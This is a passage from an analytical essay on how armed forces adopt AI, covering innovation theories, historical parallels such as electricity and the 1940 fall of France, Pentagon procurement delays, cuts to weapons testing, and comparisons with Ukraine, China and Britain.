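On this account, the best sign that a force is adopting AI would be that it promotes officers who understand the technology. This process is slow. An American who learned to fly at 25 in 1921 was 48 when carrier warfare matured, while AI models now go out of date within months. If Rosen is right, forces will also resist AI that threatens prestigious jobs and readily accept other AI. Horowitz gives an example of each. Project Maven, which processed drone footage, threatened no high-status specialty. But the US Navy, which could have developed an armed, stealthy drone from its experimental X-47B, chose the MQ-25, a drone that refuels crewed fighters.

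Dima Adamsky's *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010) attributes such differences to strategic culture, a country's habits of thought about war. It compares how three countries dealt with precision weapons and the sensors that guide them. The United States built them first but took years to see how much they would change war. Soviet theorists saw this early, but Soviet industry could not keep up. Israel used the weapons in battle and theorised about them later.

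Applied to AI, this suggests that different countries will succeed at different parts of adoption. Chinese strategists may describe "intelligent warfare" in detail before their forces can fight that way, while American units may have the tools for years before anyone writes the doctrine. Israel may again improvise in combat and write the doctrine afterwards. As Horowitz notes, cultural explanations risk circularity at least as much as his own theory does, because it is hard to tell whether a culture is open to a technology until the force has tried to adopt it. He also cites Theo Farrell's research on the Irish Army, which after independence copied stronger armies even where this did not suit it. Smaller air forces might likewise keep buying a few expensive crewed aircraft because the great powers fly them, even if swarms of cheap drones would serve them better.

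The explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different responses to a dangerous rival. Posen would expect change within a few years, as soon as civilians intervene. Rosen would expect it to take about a generation, unless senior officers had already begun to promote the right people. Horowitz would expect the speed to depend on how much reorganisation the system requires, which is very little for office chatbots and a great deal for software that runs a whole battle. Horowitz's explanation is the most useful for AI because it allows for the same force adopting one kind quickly and another slowly.

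### Electricity and the slow gains from general-purpose technology

Unlike an aircraft carrier, AI has thousands of uses, most of them civilian. Horowitz therefore considers two possible futures. If military AI stays close to commercial AI, it will spread quickly and no country's lead will last. Countries would then have systems of similar quality and might compete on quantity again. If the most important systems have no civilian counterpart, as may be true of software that coordinates a whole operation, they will be hard to copy. A lead will then last longer, and the main contest will be among the great powers.

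In *Engines of power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe dispute the idea that AI's civilian origins will quickly level differences between armed forces. They treat AI as a **general-purpose technology**, one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and delivers its full benefit only when people make complementary changes. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. They argue that such a technology affects armed forces through many small improvements and through higher industrial output. They expect the gains to take decades and to go mainly to forces that can draw on a broad civilian base of industry and skills.

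The main case is electricity. Engineers had a practical dynamo in 1866 and the transformer in 1886, and writers at the time predicted electric death rays. Armed forces instead got searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of naval guns. Adoption was slow. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless by 1900, but its global network was still patchy in 1914. Germany's air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

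Armed forces also had to compete with industry for people. In the years before 1914, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants roughly $40 a month, when civilians with similar skills could make about $100. The army also had to give up its own electrical standard, direct current, because civilian industry had settled on alternating current.

Without a strong electrical industry, Russia's military struggled to equip itself with electrical technology. It paid for research, trained scientists and subsidised manufacturers, and its electric mines were good enough for Japan to send a delegation to study them. But the country had no leading electrical company and too few engineers, and its output of electricity per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans learned Russian marching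 orders from poorly protected messages and took about 100,000 prisoners.

Russia was behind Britain in many ways, so its slow adoption of electricity might have simply reflected a poor economy or a badly run military. To check this, Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with the submarine, a new weapon of the same period that had few civilian uses. Russia nearly kept up with Britain in submarines. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its *Bars* class sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic, where British submarines sank 15. Russia did better with submarines because a small group of specialists could run the fleet, while electrifying an army took a whole industry.

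The comparison is clever, but it covers only two technologies and two countries. It is also somewhat imperfect, because Russia depended on Germany for submarine engines, so its weak electrical industry held back its submarines too.

If AI follows electricity's timetable, the breakthroughs of the early 2010s will not transform armed forces until around the 2050s. Adoption will probably be faster than that. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge evidence that each new general-purpose technology has taken less time than the last to raise productivity. Unlike electricity, AI can also do some of the work of its own adoption, such as writing software and training material. Ding and Dafoe argue more convincingly that an armed force will benefit more from access to many ordinary AI engineers, who can adapt general models to hundreds of military jobs, than from a few star researchers.

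### Does commercial AI level the field?

The argument that AI could level differences between states has become stronger since Horowitz made it in 2018. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka judged that the best of these models were only months behind the best closed ones. A state that could never have trained such a model can therefore run one that would have been among the world's best a few months earlier.

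Rivals can also copy closed models through **distillation**. They send a strong "teacher" model many questions and train a weaker "student" model to imitate the answers, without seeing the teacher's inner workings. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that distillation is a major reason Chinese models have caught up despite American limits on chip exports. Elbaum cites one popular leaderboard on which the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent.

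Distillation still needs a capable student model. To show how cheaply it can be done, Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford experiment that cost $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. But the Stanford team started with Llama, so the $600 was in addition to what Meta had already spent. A country with no strong model of its own would have to download one first, which is now easy because of open-weight models.

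All of this levels access. Adoption depends on other things, and most of them cannot be downloaded.

Access to data is one reason some armed forces adopt AI sooner than others. Public models have been trained on few classified radar tracks and little footage of a particular enemy's vehicles under camouflage. Forces that have recently fought, or that share intelligence with a country that has, can train models on data that others lack. Military software also has to withstand jamming and deliberate deception, which few commercial products face.

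Computing power is less of a barrier to adoption than it may seem. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but Horowitz points out that running a finished one takes far less computing. A small state can therefore download a good model and run it for a few headquarters. Serving a million users on secure networks is much harder, as the Pentagon has found.

People with AI skills are scarce everywhere, and private companies can outbid armies for them, as they could for electricians a century ago. A country with many AI companies at least has such people to hire, borrow or call up.

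New ways of organising forces probably spread slowest of all. Horowitz notes that by the mid-nineteenth century every country in Europe had gained access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and direct large armies quickly. In 1940 France and Britain had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, as Germany did, but Germany had an advantage in how it used them together.

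Elbaum wants the Pentagon to negotiate a period of exclusive access to new American models before their public release. He accepts that access is not enough, and also proposes a faster system for adapting models to military work. The faster system matters more. In a hypothetical example, country A gets the best closed model on the day it is finished, and needs 24 months to deliver it to units and train them. Country B waits three months for an equally good open model and needs 12 months for delivery and training. B's units are using the model after 15 months, nine months before A's. To overtake B, A would have to cut its own delay by more than nine months. Exclusive access shorter than nine months would not be enough on its own.

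## Why does military procurement take so long, and who buys faster?

Country A's 24 months would be quick by American standards. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 75 major weapon programmes. Of these, 43 have reached initial operational capability, meaning that some units have the system and can operate and maintain it. They took 132 months on average, or 11 years. Another 17 have not reached it yet and are forecast to take an average of 149 months. That forecast is probably optimistic, because it leaves out six programmes that have not set a new date, most of them after long delays.

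Many of these programmes build aircraft, ships or missiles, which take longer to develop than software, but software can be slow too. The Pentagon spent more than 13 years and $7 billion developing OCX, a ground control system for GPS satellites, before the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025.

GAO attributes much of the delay to "linear" development, in which a programme fixes its requirements years in advance, builds to them and measures progress against an early plan. The product may be obsolete by the time it is delivered. Companies that develop complex products quickly tend to release a basic version first and improve it as users respond.

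### The steps of a purchase

A typical American purchase has seven steps. Some can overlap, and urgent purchases shorten several of them. The times are rough.

| Step | What has to happen | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A service writes down what it needs, and other offices agree | Months to years |
| Budget request | The service fits the purchase into a future budget | About a year before the request goes to Congress |
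| Appropriation | Congress votes the money | About eight months, from February to the start of the fiscal year in October, or longer if Congress is late |
| Contract | Companies bid, and officials choose one | Months to a year or more |
| Testing | Testers check that the system works in realistic conditions | Weeks for a cheap drone, years for an aircraft |
| Security approval | Officials allow the software to run on military networks | Often months |
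| Delivery | The company supplies the first units | Days for software, years for a ship |

A procurement program that starts quickly can still take years to finish. In 2011 the US Navy received an urgent request for what became the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter. Steckler notes that the Navy awarded a contract in 2012 and that the aircraft first flew in 2013. Development and testing then took another six years. Accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to give up the aircraft.

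The budget process suits ships better than AI, because Congress wants to know in advance what it is paying for. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Steckler that a House subcommittee had demanded a line-by-line account of his budget request. He needed room to experiment and left the meeting feeling that he had been "punched in the face for 30 minutes". The subcommittee had a reason to ask, since control of spending is its main power over the Pentagon. When Congress misses the October deadline, it usually passes a stopgap budget, which generally funds existing programmes but blocks new ones.

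Old equipment also ties up money. The Air Force tried for more than a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and spend the money on one better able to survive jamming. Congress repeatedly refused because it was unhappy with the plans for a replacement.

### Six generations behind on delivery day

Suppose a force has the money to buy an AI model and spends six months each on the requirement, the contract, testing and security approval. The procurement lag is 4 × 6 = 24 months. If the developer releases a new model every four months, the one the force receives will be 24 ÷ 4 = 6 generations behind the latest.

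If the force also has to wait 20 months for a budget, the lag grows to 44 months and the model is 11 generations behind. A force with the shorter, 24-month lag that keeps its model until a second purchase arrives two years later will be 12 generations behind by then.

How much the delay matters depends on the job. Software that finds tanks in drone footage may still work well after two years if the enemy's tanks and camouflage have not changed, but a model that writes code or plans operations would be far behind the best available. A rival may also be slow. If it lags by 12 months, it is three generations behind the newest model and only three ahead of a force that lags by two years.

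A force can avoid most of the problem by buying a service instead of a particular model. The contract then covers whatever the company releases, and only testing and security approval have to be repeated. If a new model comes out every four months and these checks take one month, the force is out of date for one month in every four, and never by more than one generation.

### Replicator and LUCAS

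Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, launched Replicator to get around the usual delays, but by its August 2025 deadline it had delivered hundreds of drones instead of thousands. According to Steckler, most were Switchblades, small flying bombs that circle until they find a target. They cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy. Hicks had chosen to use the services' existing money instead of asking for a separate budget, to save time. But because the money was theirs, the services insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee from the services chose the aircraft, and some of its officers may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. Separate offices then managed the Switchblade's airframe and its munition.

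Bureaucracy was probably not the only reason Replicator missed its target, and the program might have missed it even if it had been run perfectly. American factories make few cheap drones, and US rules keep Chinese components out of weapons. One manufacturer said this made American drones "literally 100 times more expensive" to build. The Switchblade had also struggled against Russian jamming in Ukraine, which Steckler attributes to limited early testing.

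Procurement of the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS) went much better. SpektreWorks, which had perhaps as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and less than a year later US forces were using the drone in combat against Iran. SpektreWorks had copied the Shahed, an Iranian attack drone already proven in Ukraine and the Middle East, so the Pentagon did not have to spend years working out what it wanted. The contract came through a programme the Pentagon set up in 2022 to buy new technology quickly.

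LUCAS shows that the Pentagon can buy a simple weapon quickly from a small company, but not that it can buy thousands. Steckler notes that the company's capacity remains unclear. Replicator's timeline also starts earlier in the process, at the announcement, before anyone had chosen a drone, while LUCAS's starts at the contract. LUCAS succeeded because it used a cheap, proven airframe, so it is weak evidence of how fast the Pentagon can buy advanced AI.

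The Pentagon already had a faster route for more complicated systems, the "middle tier" of acquisition, which should produce a working prototype or finished equipment within five years. It reduces paperwork, but that doesn't make unfinished technology ready sooner. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that GAO examined entered it with immature technology, which for most systems means that nobody had shown a prototype working in realistic conditions. Eight of the 18 were still in the middle tier in 2026, and seven of those still had immature technology. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter, whose main technologies were ready at the start, reached full production within five years.

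The Army's augmented-reality headset for close combat is a worse case. GAO found that the programme had yet to deliver an operational capability after three separate purchasing efforts in eight years.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The United States has been trying to reform military procurement since at least 1960, and the Army's history of those attempts, published in 2011, is subtitled *An Elusive Goal*. Nurkin and Konaev (2022), in *Eye to eye in AI*, blamed the slow adoption of AI on bureaucracy, outdated contracting and a culture that avoids risk. The Trump administration has tried to change all three at once.

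In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to simplify its purchasing. The department then abolished the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, its slow process for approving requirements. In November Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that "portfolio acquisition executives" would replace the officials who ran separate programmes. Each executive controls a group of related purchases, so one person could manage both the drone and munition sides of a weapon like the Switchblade.

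Steckler supports much of this but sees drawbacks. The old requirements process was slow, but it showed companies what to build and buyers what to look for. The new executives take on contracting, airworthiness and cybersecurity work that several teams used to share, and the Pentagon lost about 8 percent of its civilian workforce in 2025. Central control does not guarantee speed, either. A single office has run the F-35 fighter for three services since 2001, and the programme is more than a decade late.

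The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 went further by creating a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any rule on testing, contracting or hiring that is not required by law. The strategy also requires the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. In June, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which repeated this deadline and called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum also made assurance, meaning work to ensure that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars. But according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), it neither made an office responsible for assurance nor directed any money to it.

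The 30-day rule addresses the problem of the six generations, but it works best for chatbots and other software that a company can update remotely. A drone in a warehouse may need new chips before it can run a new model, and a targeting team may need new training each time the software changes.

### What the reforms have produced so far

The strategy set July 2026 as the deadline for the first demonstrations of the Pace Setting Projects, the Pentagon's priority uses of AI. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed the deadline and had not disclosed the projects' status. These projects were supposed to prove that the new approach was faster, so even a short delay matters more than it would for most weapon programmes.

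In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its AI office, which had reported directly to the deputy defence secretary, into its research and engineering branch. Some analysts feared that the move would sideline AI, but Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it had created an opportunity "to move much more quickly". Mapes was describing his own office. GenAI.mil, which has given many people access to AI, is stronger evidence of progress at the Pentagon.

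The Pentagon has cut the staff who check whether weapons work. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its independent testing office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. The actual cut depends on how many posts were filled. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts the number of filled posts at 106, while The Washington Times (2025) counted 82 civilian employees at the time of the order. The office later regained some posts and had 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

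The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. The office's civilian posts fell faster, from 126 to 45, so the number of programmes per post rose from about two to nearly four. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), staff said they now had to oversee more programmes each, some in fields they did not know. They also feared that the services could use the middle tier to avoid combat-realistic tests. In February 2026 the oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts.

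The order also removed senior civilian posts. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) quotes GAO's finding that these posts had put the testers "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes. Without that standing, testers may find it harder to tell those leaders that a new weapon does not work.

GAO has found a greater risk of hidden faults, but no case in which the cuts let a faulty weapon reach troops. That is only mildly reassuring, because such a fault could take years to discover, and fewer people are now looking for it.

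Oversight of AI is also thin. The AI office is short of responsible AI staff, whose work includes testing and monitoring. The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to GAO's October 2026 report, which Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) summarises. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, Air Force officials building their own oversight system had trouble learning what other parts of the department were doing. GAO recommended that the AI office set out the council's duties and how often it meets, and the Pentagon agreed.

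### The Anthropic dispute as a supply problem

Until May 2026, Anthropic was the only leading AI company with permission to run its models on the Pentagon's most highly classified networks. US forces used its Claude model through Maven in the war with Iran. Anthropic wanted to enforce limits on how the military used Claude, but the Pentagon's January strategy called for models without company restrictions that might prevent lawful military uses. Steckler writes that the dispute concerned domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

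The Pentagon had only one approved supplier, which left it with little power in the dispute over limits because approving another takes time. It responded on 1 May by expanding the list from one company to eight. It can now switch suppliers more easily, although a unit that switches may still have to adjust its software and retrain its staff.

More suppliers also mean more testing. If eight companies each release a new model every four months, the Pentagon receives 24 models a year, or one about every 15 days. If it applied the 30-day rule to all of them, it would always have about two evaluations under way. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the department has not expanded its evaluation facilities, workforce or legal staff to match.

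### Is speed worth the risk?

Hegseth has argued for faster procurement by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." On this view, the Pentagon should accept more failed purchases so that troops are less likely to fight with outdated equipment. GAO accepts part of the argument. Its auditors, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Can the Pentagon Buy Faster*, note that every month of delay leaves troops relying on older, less capable equipment. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, units urgently requested vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, and Steckler writes that years of delay led to the deaths of hundreds of soldiers and marines.

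Critics of faster procurement point to weapons that were fielded before they were ready. The US military rushed the M-16 rifle to Vietnam, where it often failed. In the Second World War, the B-29 bomber went into production before testing was complete, and engine problems destroyed more of them than enemy fire did. Senator Jack Reed called the cuts to the testing office "reckless and damaging".

Supporters of faster procurement can reply that long testing does not guarantee a good weapon either, as the Fire Scout showed. They can also point to Ukraine, where soldiers do much of the testing and one told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

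Whether the soldier is right depends on whether a month of testing is worthwhile. Let b be the benefit of having a system one month earlier, p the chance that a month of testing would find a serious fault, and h the harm if troops met that fault in combat. Testing is worthwhile if p × h is greater than b. Suppose b is 10 and p is 0.2. For a cheap drone with an h of 20, testing prevents an expected harm of 4 but gives up a benefit of 10, so the force should skip it. For targeting software with an h of 200, testing prevents an expected harm of 40 and is well worth the delay.

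The soldier's rule also works only when people can see the fault. A drone crash is easy to notice, but a targeting model that mistakes one building in fifty for a barracks may go on doing so unnoticed for months. Learning by failure therefore often works poorly for AI, even when the software is cheap.

Kane and Chaudhry add that rushing can slow adoption, because operators who do not know when a fielded model fails may stop trusting it and work around it. As evidence of how unreliable models can be, they cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. AI has improved a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to the models now arriving. Test results go out of date quickly, which is a reason to run frequent, fast tests and to have the staff to run them.

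Cutting testers would save a lot of time only if testing were the main cause of delay. Programmes told GAO that they were late because of immature technology, faulty software and poor test results, among other reasons. Testing reveals such problems, and skipping it would leave them unfixed. The Pentagon could save more time by starting with technology that works, as GAO recommends and the department has agreed to do.

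### Ukraine, China, Britain and NATO

Comparing countries is difficult because some publish the results they hope for rather than those they have achieved, so the table separates the two. The Ukrainian figures come from Steckler. The British and NATO entries come from *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (2026), an article by Branko Ruzic, a defence analyst who advises European ministries. The Chinese entry comes from a *Foreign Affairs* article by three CSET researchers, which the Ukrainian news site Hvylya summarised.

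| Buyer | Target or intention | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Get new equipment to the front as fast as possible | Testing and approval of unmanned systems in as little as two weeks, down from one or two years before 2022 |
| China | Cheap, rapid experiments with AI in every kind of warfare | Many purchasing documents set short deadlines, but outsiders cannot see how many the suppliers met |
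| Britain | Cut purchasing from six years to two | 100,000 drones delivered to Ukraine in 2025, up from 10,000 in 2024 |
| NATO members | Apply Ukraine's lessons to their own forces | Companies test and update systems in Ukraine, mostly outside normal purchasing |

Ukraine is the best documented example of fast military procurement. Charities and a government fundraising platform pay for urgent needs within days, and a state programme called Brave1 moves civilian technology into combat within weeks. Developers work close to the units and change the software as the enemy adapts. The fastest case took two weeks, but that covered only testing and approval. Ukrainian soldiers say a new drone pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective.

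Even Ukraine, which can adopt a $500 drone very quickly, is not fast at everything. Its senior leaders at first resisted small, remotely piloted attack drones, and later those that trail a fibre-optic cable, because they seemed too primitive. Complex weapons have taken much longer to arrive. The United States agreed to the transfer of F-16 fighters in May 2023, but the first arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently.

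The evidence that China buys faster is indirect. The CSET researchers read thousands of Chinese military purchasing documents and found "fast-paced and relatively inexpensive experimentation". China's government also subsidises companies that adapt civilian products for military use. Short tender deadlines show urgency, but they don't show that goods arrive on time. American documents also set short deadlines, and Replicator missed its own. An earlier CSET study, which Nurkin and Konaev cite, estimated from 343 contracts that China's military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Spending on that scale shows serious interest, but the study dates from 2021 and gives no delivery times.

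Britain increased its drone deliveries tenfold, but the drones went to Ukraine's units. British officials can buy quickly for an ally at war, while the two-year limit for Britain's own forces remains a minister's aim. Other NATO members also move faster when they work with Ukraine. German contractors send software updates straight to the front, and since July 2025 a Ukrainian programme has invited foreign companies to test weapons there. The companies learn a great deal, but their own countries' armed forces may still have to wait for the normal purchasing process.

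### Ruzic's three models and the Lancet

Ruzic distinguishes three models of procurement. In the Western model, officials try to remove legal, ethical and technical risks before a weapon reaches troops, which typically takes five to ten years. In the Russian model, engineers send an imperfect weapon to the front and improve it with each production run. China combines Western resources with Russian tolerance for risk, and its government steers civilian technology into military use. Ruzic treats Ukraine as a separate, wartime system that countries at peace cannot copy in full.

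The main evidence for the Russian model is the Lancet, an exploding drone that costs $30,000 to $35,000. Open-source trackers had recorded about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024, many on guns, radars and air-defence launchers worth millions of dollars. Russia claimed that 77.7 percent of the strikes hit their targets.

That hit rate comes from a government at war, and trackers rely heavily on published videos, which rarely show misses. If the 77.7 percent rate is accurate, drones priced at $30,000 to $35,000 cost about $39,000 to $45,000 per hit. If the true rate were only 25 percent, a hit would cost $120,000 to $140,000. That is still far less than the value of a launcher worth several million dollars, so the case for cheap drones holds even if Russia greatly exaggerated.

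The case for Russia's way of buying drones is weaker. Ruzic gives detailed figures for one successful Russian drone, the Lancet, but no comparable figures for Russian failures or for similar Western and Ukrainian drones. The Lancet's success could owe as much to a good design or a large supply of exposed targets as to fast procurement. Its success also depended on smuggled Western parts, including Nvidia computing modules.

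Ruzic's comparison of a small drone with the American Reaper is too simple. A $30 million Reaper that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, against $30,000 for a small drone that destroys one. The Reaper would match the small drone if it survived to destroy 1,000 targets. The calculation also assumes that every small drone hits. It leaves out the Reaper's missiles and crew, which would favor the small drone, and the Reaper's surveillance work, which would favor the Reaper.

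Ruzic's central claim is that hardship forces armies to make better choices. China fits this poorly because it supposedly made the same choices with plenty of money. Ruzic replies that China shows rich countries can make these choices deliberately. If so, hardship is only one reason armies make them, and a government's willingness to accept risk may matter more. The evidence on China is also thin. It includes an exercise with unmanned boats, which shows that China has them but not how quickly it bought them. It also includes military newspaper articles, but these discuss exploiting slow Western decisions in battle, not slow purchasing.

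Ruzic also presents Replicator as proof that the Pentagon can go from concept to fielding in 18 to 24 months. But that timeline was only a target, and Replicator had missed its goal a year before the article appeared.

Two of its proposals are still useful: judging weapons partly by their cost per confirmed effect in combat, and measuring how long a force takes to get an improved version to its units. GAO's averages stop at the first usable version, so they miss the later updates that AI depends on. Peacetime forces could also copy Ukraine's practice of placing engineers with units. Contracts that pay for results in combat would be harder to copy, because a force at peace has no such results.

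## What happens when doctrine lags behind equipment?

Under Pentagon rules, a new AI model can reach military networks within 30 days of its release. The officers who use it still have to learn when to trust it, how to check it and who may act on its output. If nobody has settled these questions, a unit may treat the new tool like the old one, leave it unused or make up its own rules.

### How armed forces write and revise doctrine

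American joint doctrine applies to all the services. Its many publications range from statements of principle to manuals on subjects such as targeting. Commanders should follow it but may depart from it when circumstances require. Policy directives are stricter, and each unit's standing procedures are more detailed.

A doctrine revision usually starts when a command reports that a publication is out of date. An author writes a draft, the services and regional commands comment on it, and the author tries to settle their disagreements before a senior officer approves the result. This commonly takes more than a year. Schools then rewrite their courses, and units rewrite their procedures and practise them.

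Much of the work of updating doctrine is editorial. The U.S. Air Force's *3-60 Summary of Key Changes* lists new terminology, repaired hyperlinks and a switch to chapters, as well as revised sections on planning and the law of war.

Military software can come into wide use before doctrine is updated. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that opens the way to greater use of AI in choosing targets. Maven was already in wide use under the older doctrine, which gave AI a smaller role.

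One reason for the delay is that the officers who approve doctrine usually built their careers on older equipment. In 2016 Michael Lundy, the general in charge of the US Army's aviation centre, argued that the Army had enough drones. "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms," he said (quoted in Steckler). The Pentagon is now trying to create careers for people who specialise in the new equipment. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that leaders of the project had until 4 December to direct the services on career fields for robotics. The new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is supposed to bring together the military's scattered drone efforts, should begin work by October 2027.

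Armed forces also get little evidence in peacetime about whether their doctrine works, and they may wait decades to find out. Exercises help, but organisers often script them. *1+1 ≠ 2*, an essay on NATO's dependence on digital systems, notes that the alliance has not put large battlegroups through an unannounced test in decades.

Retraining also takes a lot of time. Suppose 6,000 officers need a two-week course on new targeting software, and the school can take 100 at a time, 25 times a year. At 2,500 officers a year, training everyone will take 2.4 years. If the developer releases a new version every four months, the last officers will take the course seven versions after the first ones did. The course will also take up about 230 years of officers' working time in total.

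Even simple changes can take a long time. According to Steckler, the US Army began developing a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in June 2025. The Army could find out in peacetime whether soldiers could do the exercises.

### France and Germany in 1940

The best-known case of similar equipment under different doctrine is Germany's six-week defeat of France in 1940. According to Karl-Heinz Frieser's *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, Germany attacked with 2,439 tanks, while France alone had 3,254.

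Robert Doughty's *The Seeds of Disaster* attributes much of the result to what the French army called the methodical battle. Senior commanders controlled the timing of each step. Infantry advanced a short distance, usually with tanks in support, and then paused while the artillery prepared for the next advance. The army had learned this in the First World War, when attackers who outran their artillery died in huge numbers. It put the method into a manual in 1921 and kept the essentials in the 1936 revision. From 1935, officers needed the high command's approval to publish or lecture on doctrine, which discouraged them from questioning it.

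The German army had lost the First World War and had more reason to question its methods. In 1919 it assigned several hundred officers to study the war's lessons. Its later manuals taught junior leaders to pursue a general aim without waiting for detailed orders. By 1940 it had grouped its tanks in ten armoured divisions with their own infantry, artillery and engineers. The historian Williamson Murray has shown that after beating Poland in 1939, the army collected critical reports on its performance and spent the winter retraining.

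The difference mattered at Sedan. On 13 May, German infantry crossed the Meuse there without tanks, and a French division commander prepared to counterattack with tanks of his own. He spent the night waiting for orders and for his units to assemble. By the time he attacked the next morning, German tanks had crossed the river, and the counterattack failed.

Historians object to the simple version of this story, partly because the equipment was less similar than the tank counts suggest. Many French tanks had no radio, and in most of them the commander also had to load and fire the gun. Those crews could not have fought like German crews even with a new manual. Germany also had the stronger air force.

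Frieser disputes that Germany had a finished doctrine of lightning war. Most of its army walked, with horses pulling the supplies, and the rapid advance to the English Channel succeeded partly because commanders such as Heinz Guderian stretched or ignored their orders. Ernest May, in *Strange Victory*, puts more weight on surprise. France sent its best mobile forces into Belgium and the Netherlands and left Sedan, where the main attack came, weakly defended. French armour fought well where the French had expected a battle, holding up two German armoured divisions near Hannut in Belgium.

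Elizabeth Kier argues in *Imagining War* that French doctrine was partly a response to shorter conscription, not just a holdover from the last war. In 1928 parliament cut conscripts' service to one year, and the army's leaders believed that men with so little training could manage only a tightly controlled defence.

Surprise best explains why the Germans got across the Meuse, and doctrine helps explain why the French were too slow to push them back. The French did adapt. By early June, their troops on the Somme were holding strongpoints they could defend from every side, but by then France had lost much of its armour.

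### Apache helicopters and Shadow drones, 2006 to 2025

Unlike France, which kept a doctrine that had worked in an earlier war, the US Army lost one that was working in Iraq. *Army Aviation's Wasted Decade* (Steckler, 2026) gives the fullest account of how this happened.

In 2006 an Army aviation brigade in Iraq paired Apache attack helicopters with the drones of Task Force ODIN, which hunted roadside bombs and the people who planted them. The brigade's commander, A.T. Ball, counted a mission as successful if it killed the enemy without American casualties. By his figures, the success rate rose from 80 percent when the aircraft worked alone to as much as 95 percent when they worked together. Ball was reporting on his own experiment, however, and the paired aircraft may have had easier missions.

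The brigade kept changing its methods and equipment. For example, when ground towers could not carry a radio signal far enough, soldiers fitted drones to relay it. Later reports were also favorable. A battalion commander back from Afghanistan told Breaking Defense that drones had helped his Apaches in about 60 percent of their direct-fire missions. He was speaking after a press breakfast held by Boeing, which makes the Apache.

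From 2014 the Army put Apaches and Shadow drones together in permanent squadrons. It was retiring its scout helicopter and needed something to find targets for the Apaches. The Shadow was available and cost less than an armed drone. One officer said the aim was to give Shadow operators "a gun pilot mentality". In Iraq, soldiers had changed the team to suit the mission, but in the new squadrons the Army expected the drone to fit in with the helicopter.

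The Shadow drone was a poor fit for the Apache squadrons. It took a long time to launch, could not fly in winds that Apaches handled routinely, and needed a runway that soldiers sometimes had to build. The squadrons practised moving undetected, but the drone was so noisy that people compared it to a flying lawnmower. A badly placed antenna made it hard for Apache crews, who were already busy flying, to use the drone's video.

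The crews were also mismatched. Apache pilots were officers and warrant officers with long flight training, while Shadow drone operators were enlisted soldiers with less training and lower pay. The warrant officers who led drone platoons did not need to have operated a drone. When a Shadow crashed, investigators treated it almost like a helicopter crash, which discouraged units from taking risks they might have learned from.

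Jim Lollar, a former Shadow operator who saw the drone in both infantry and aviation units, told Steckler that infantry units considered it a "valued asset" for limited surveillance, while aviation units considered it "just a liability".

Word of the problems did not reach senior leaders. When mid-ranking officers questioned the pairing, their superiors blamed poor leadership or lack of effort. Steckler's own squadron became the first to qualify Apache and Shadow crews together at the Army's highest level of aerial gunnery, but the organisers had designed the exercise around the Shadow's limits, so the result made the pairing look better than it was. Units that went to war left their Shadows behind, and the Army ended the effort in 2025. New Apache pilots now read about working with drones in student handouts "but they never actually get to do it", according to a soldier quoted in AviationPros'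 *Fort Carson Apache Pilots Collaborate with Gray Eagle Drones*.

Steckler took part in the programme and has strong views about it, though a former squadron commander gave him a similar account. The Shadow also failed partly because it was noisy and slow to launch, which doctrine could not have fixed. With better doctrine, the Army could have returned it to the infantry or recognised years earlier that it needed a different drone.

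### Ten reviewers and 5,000 targets

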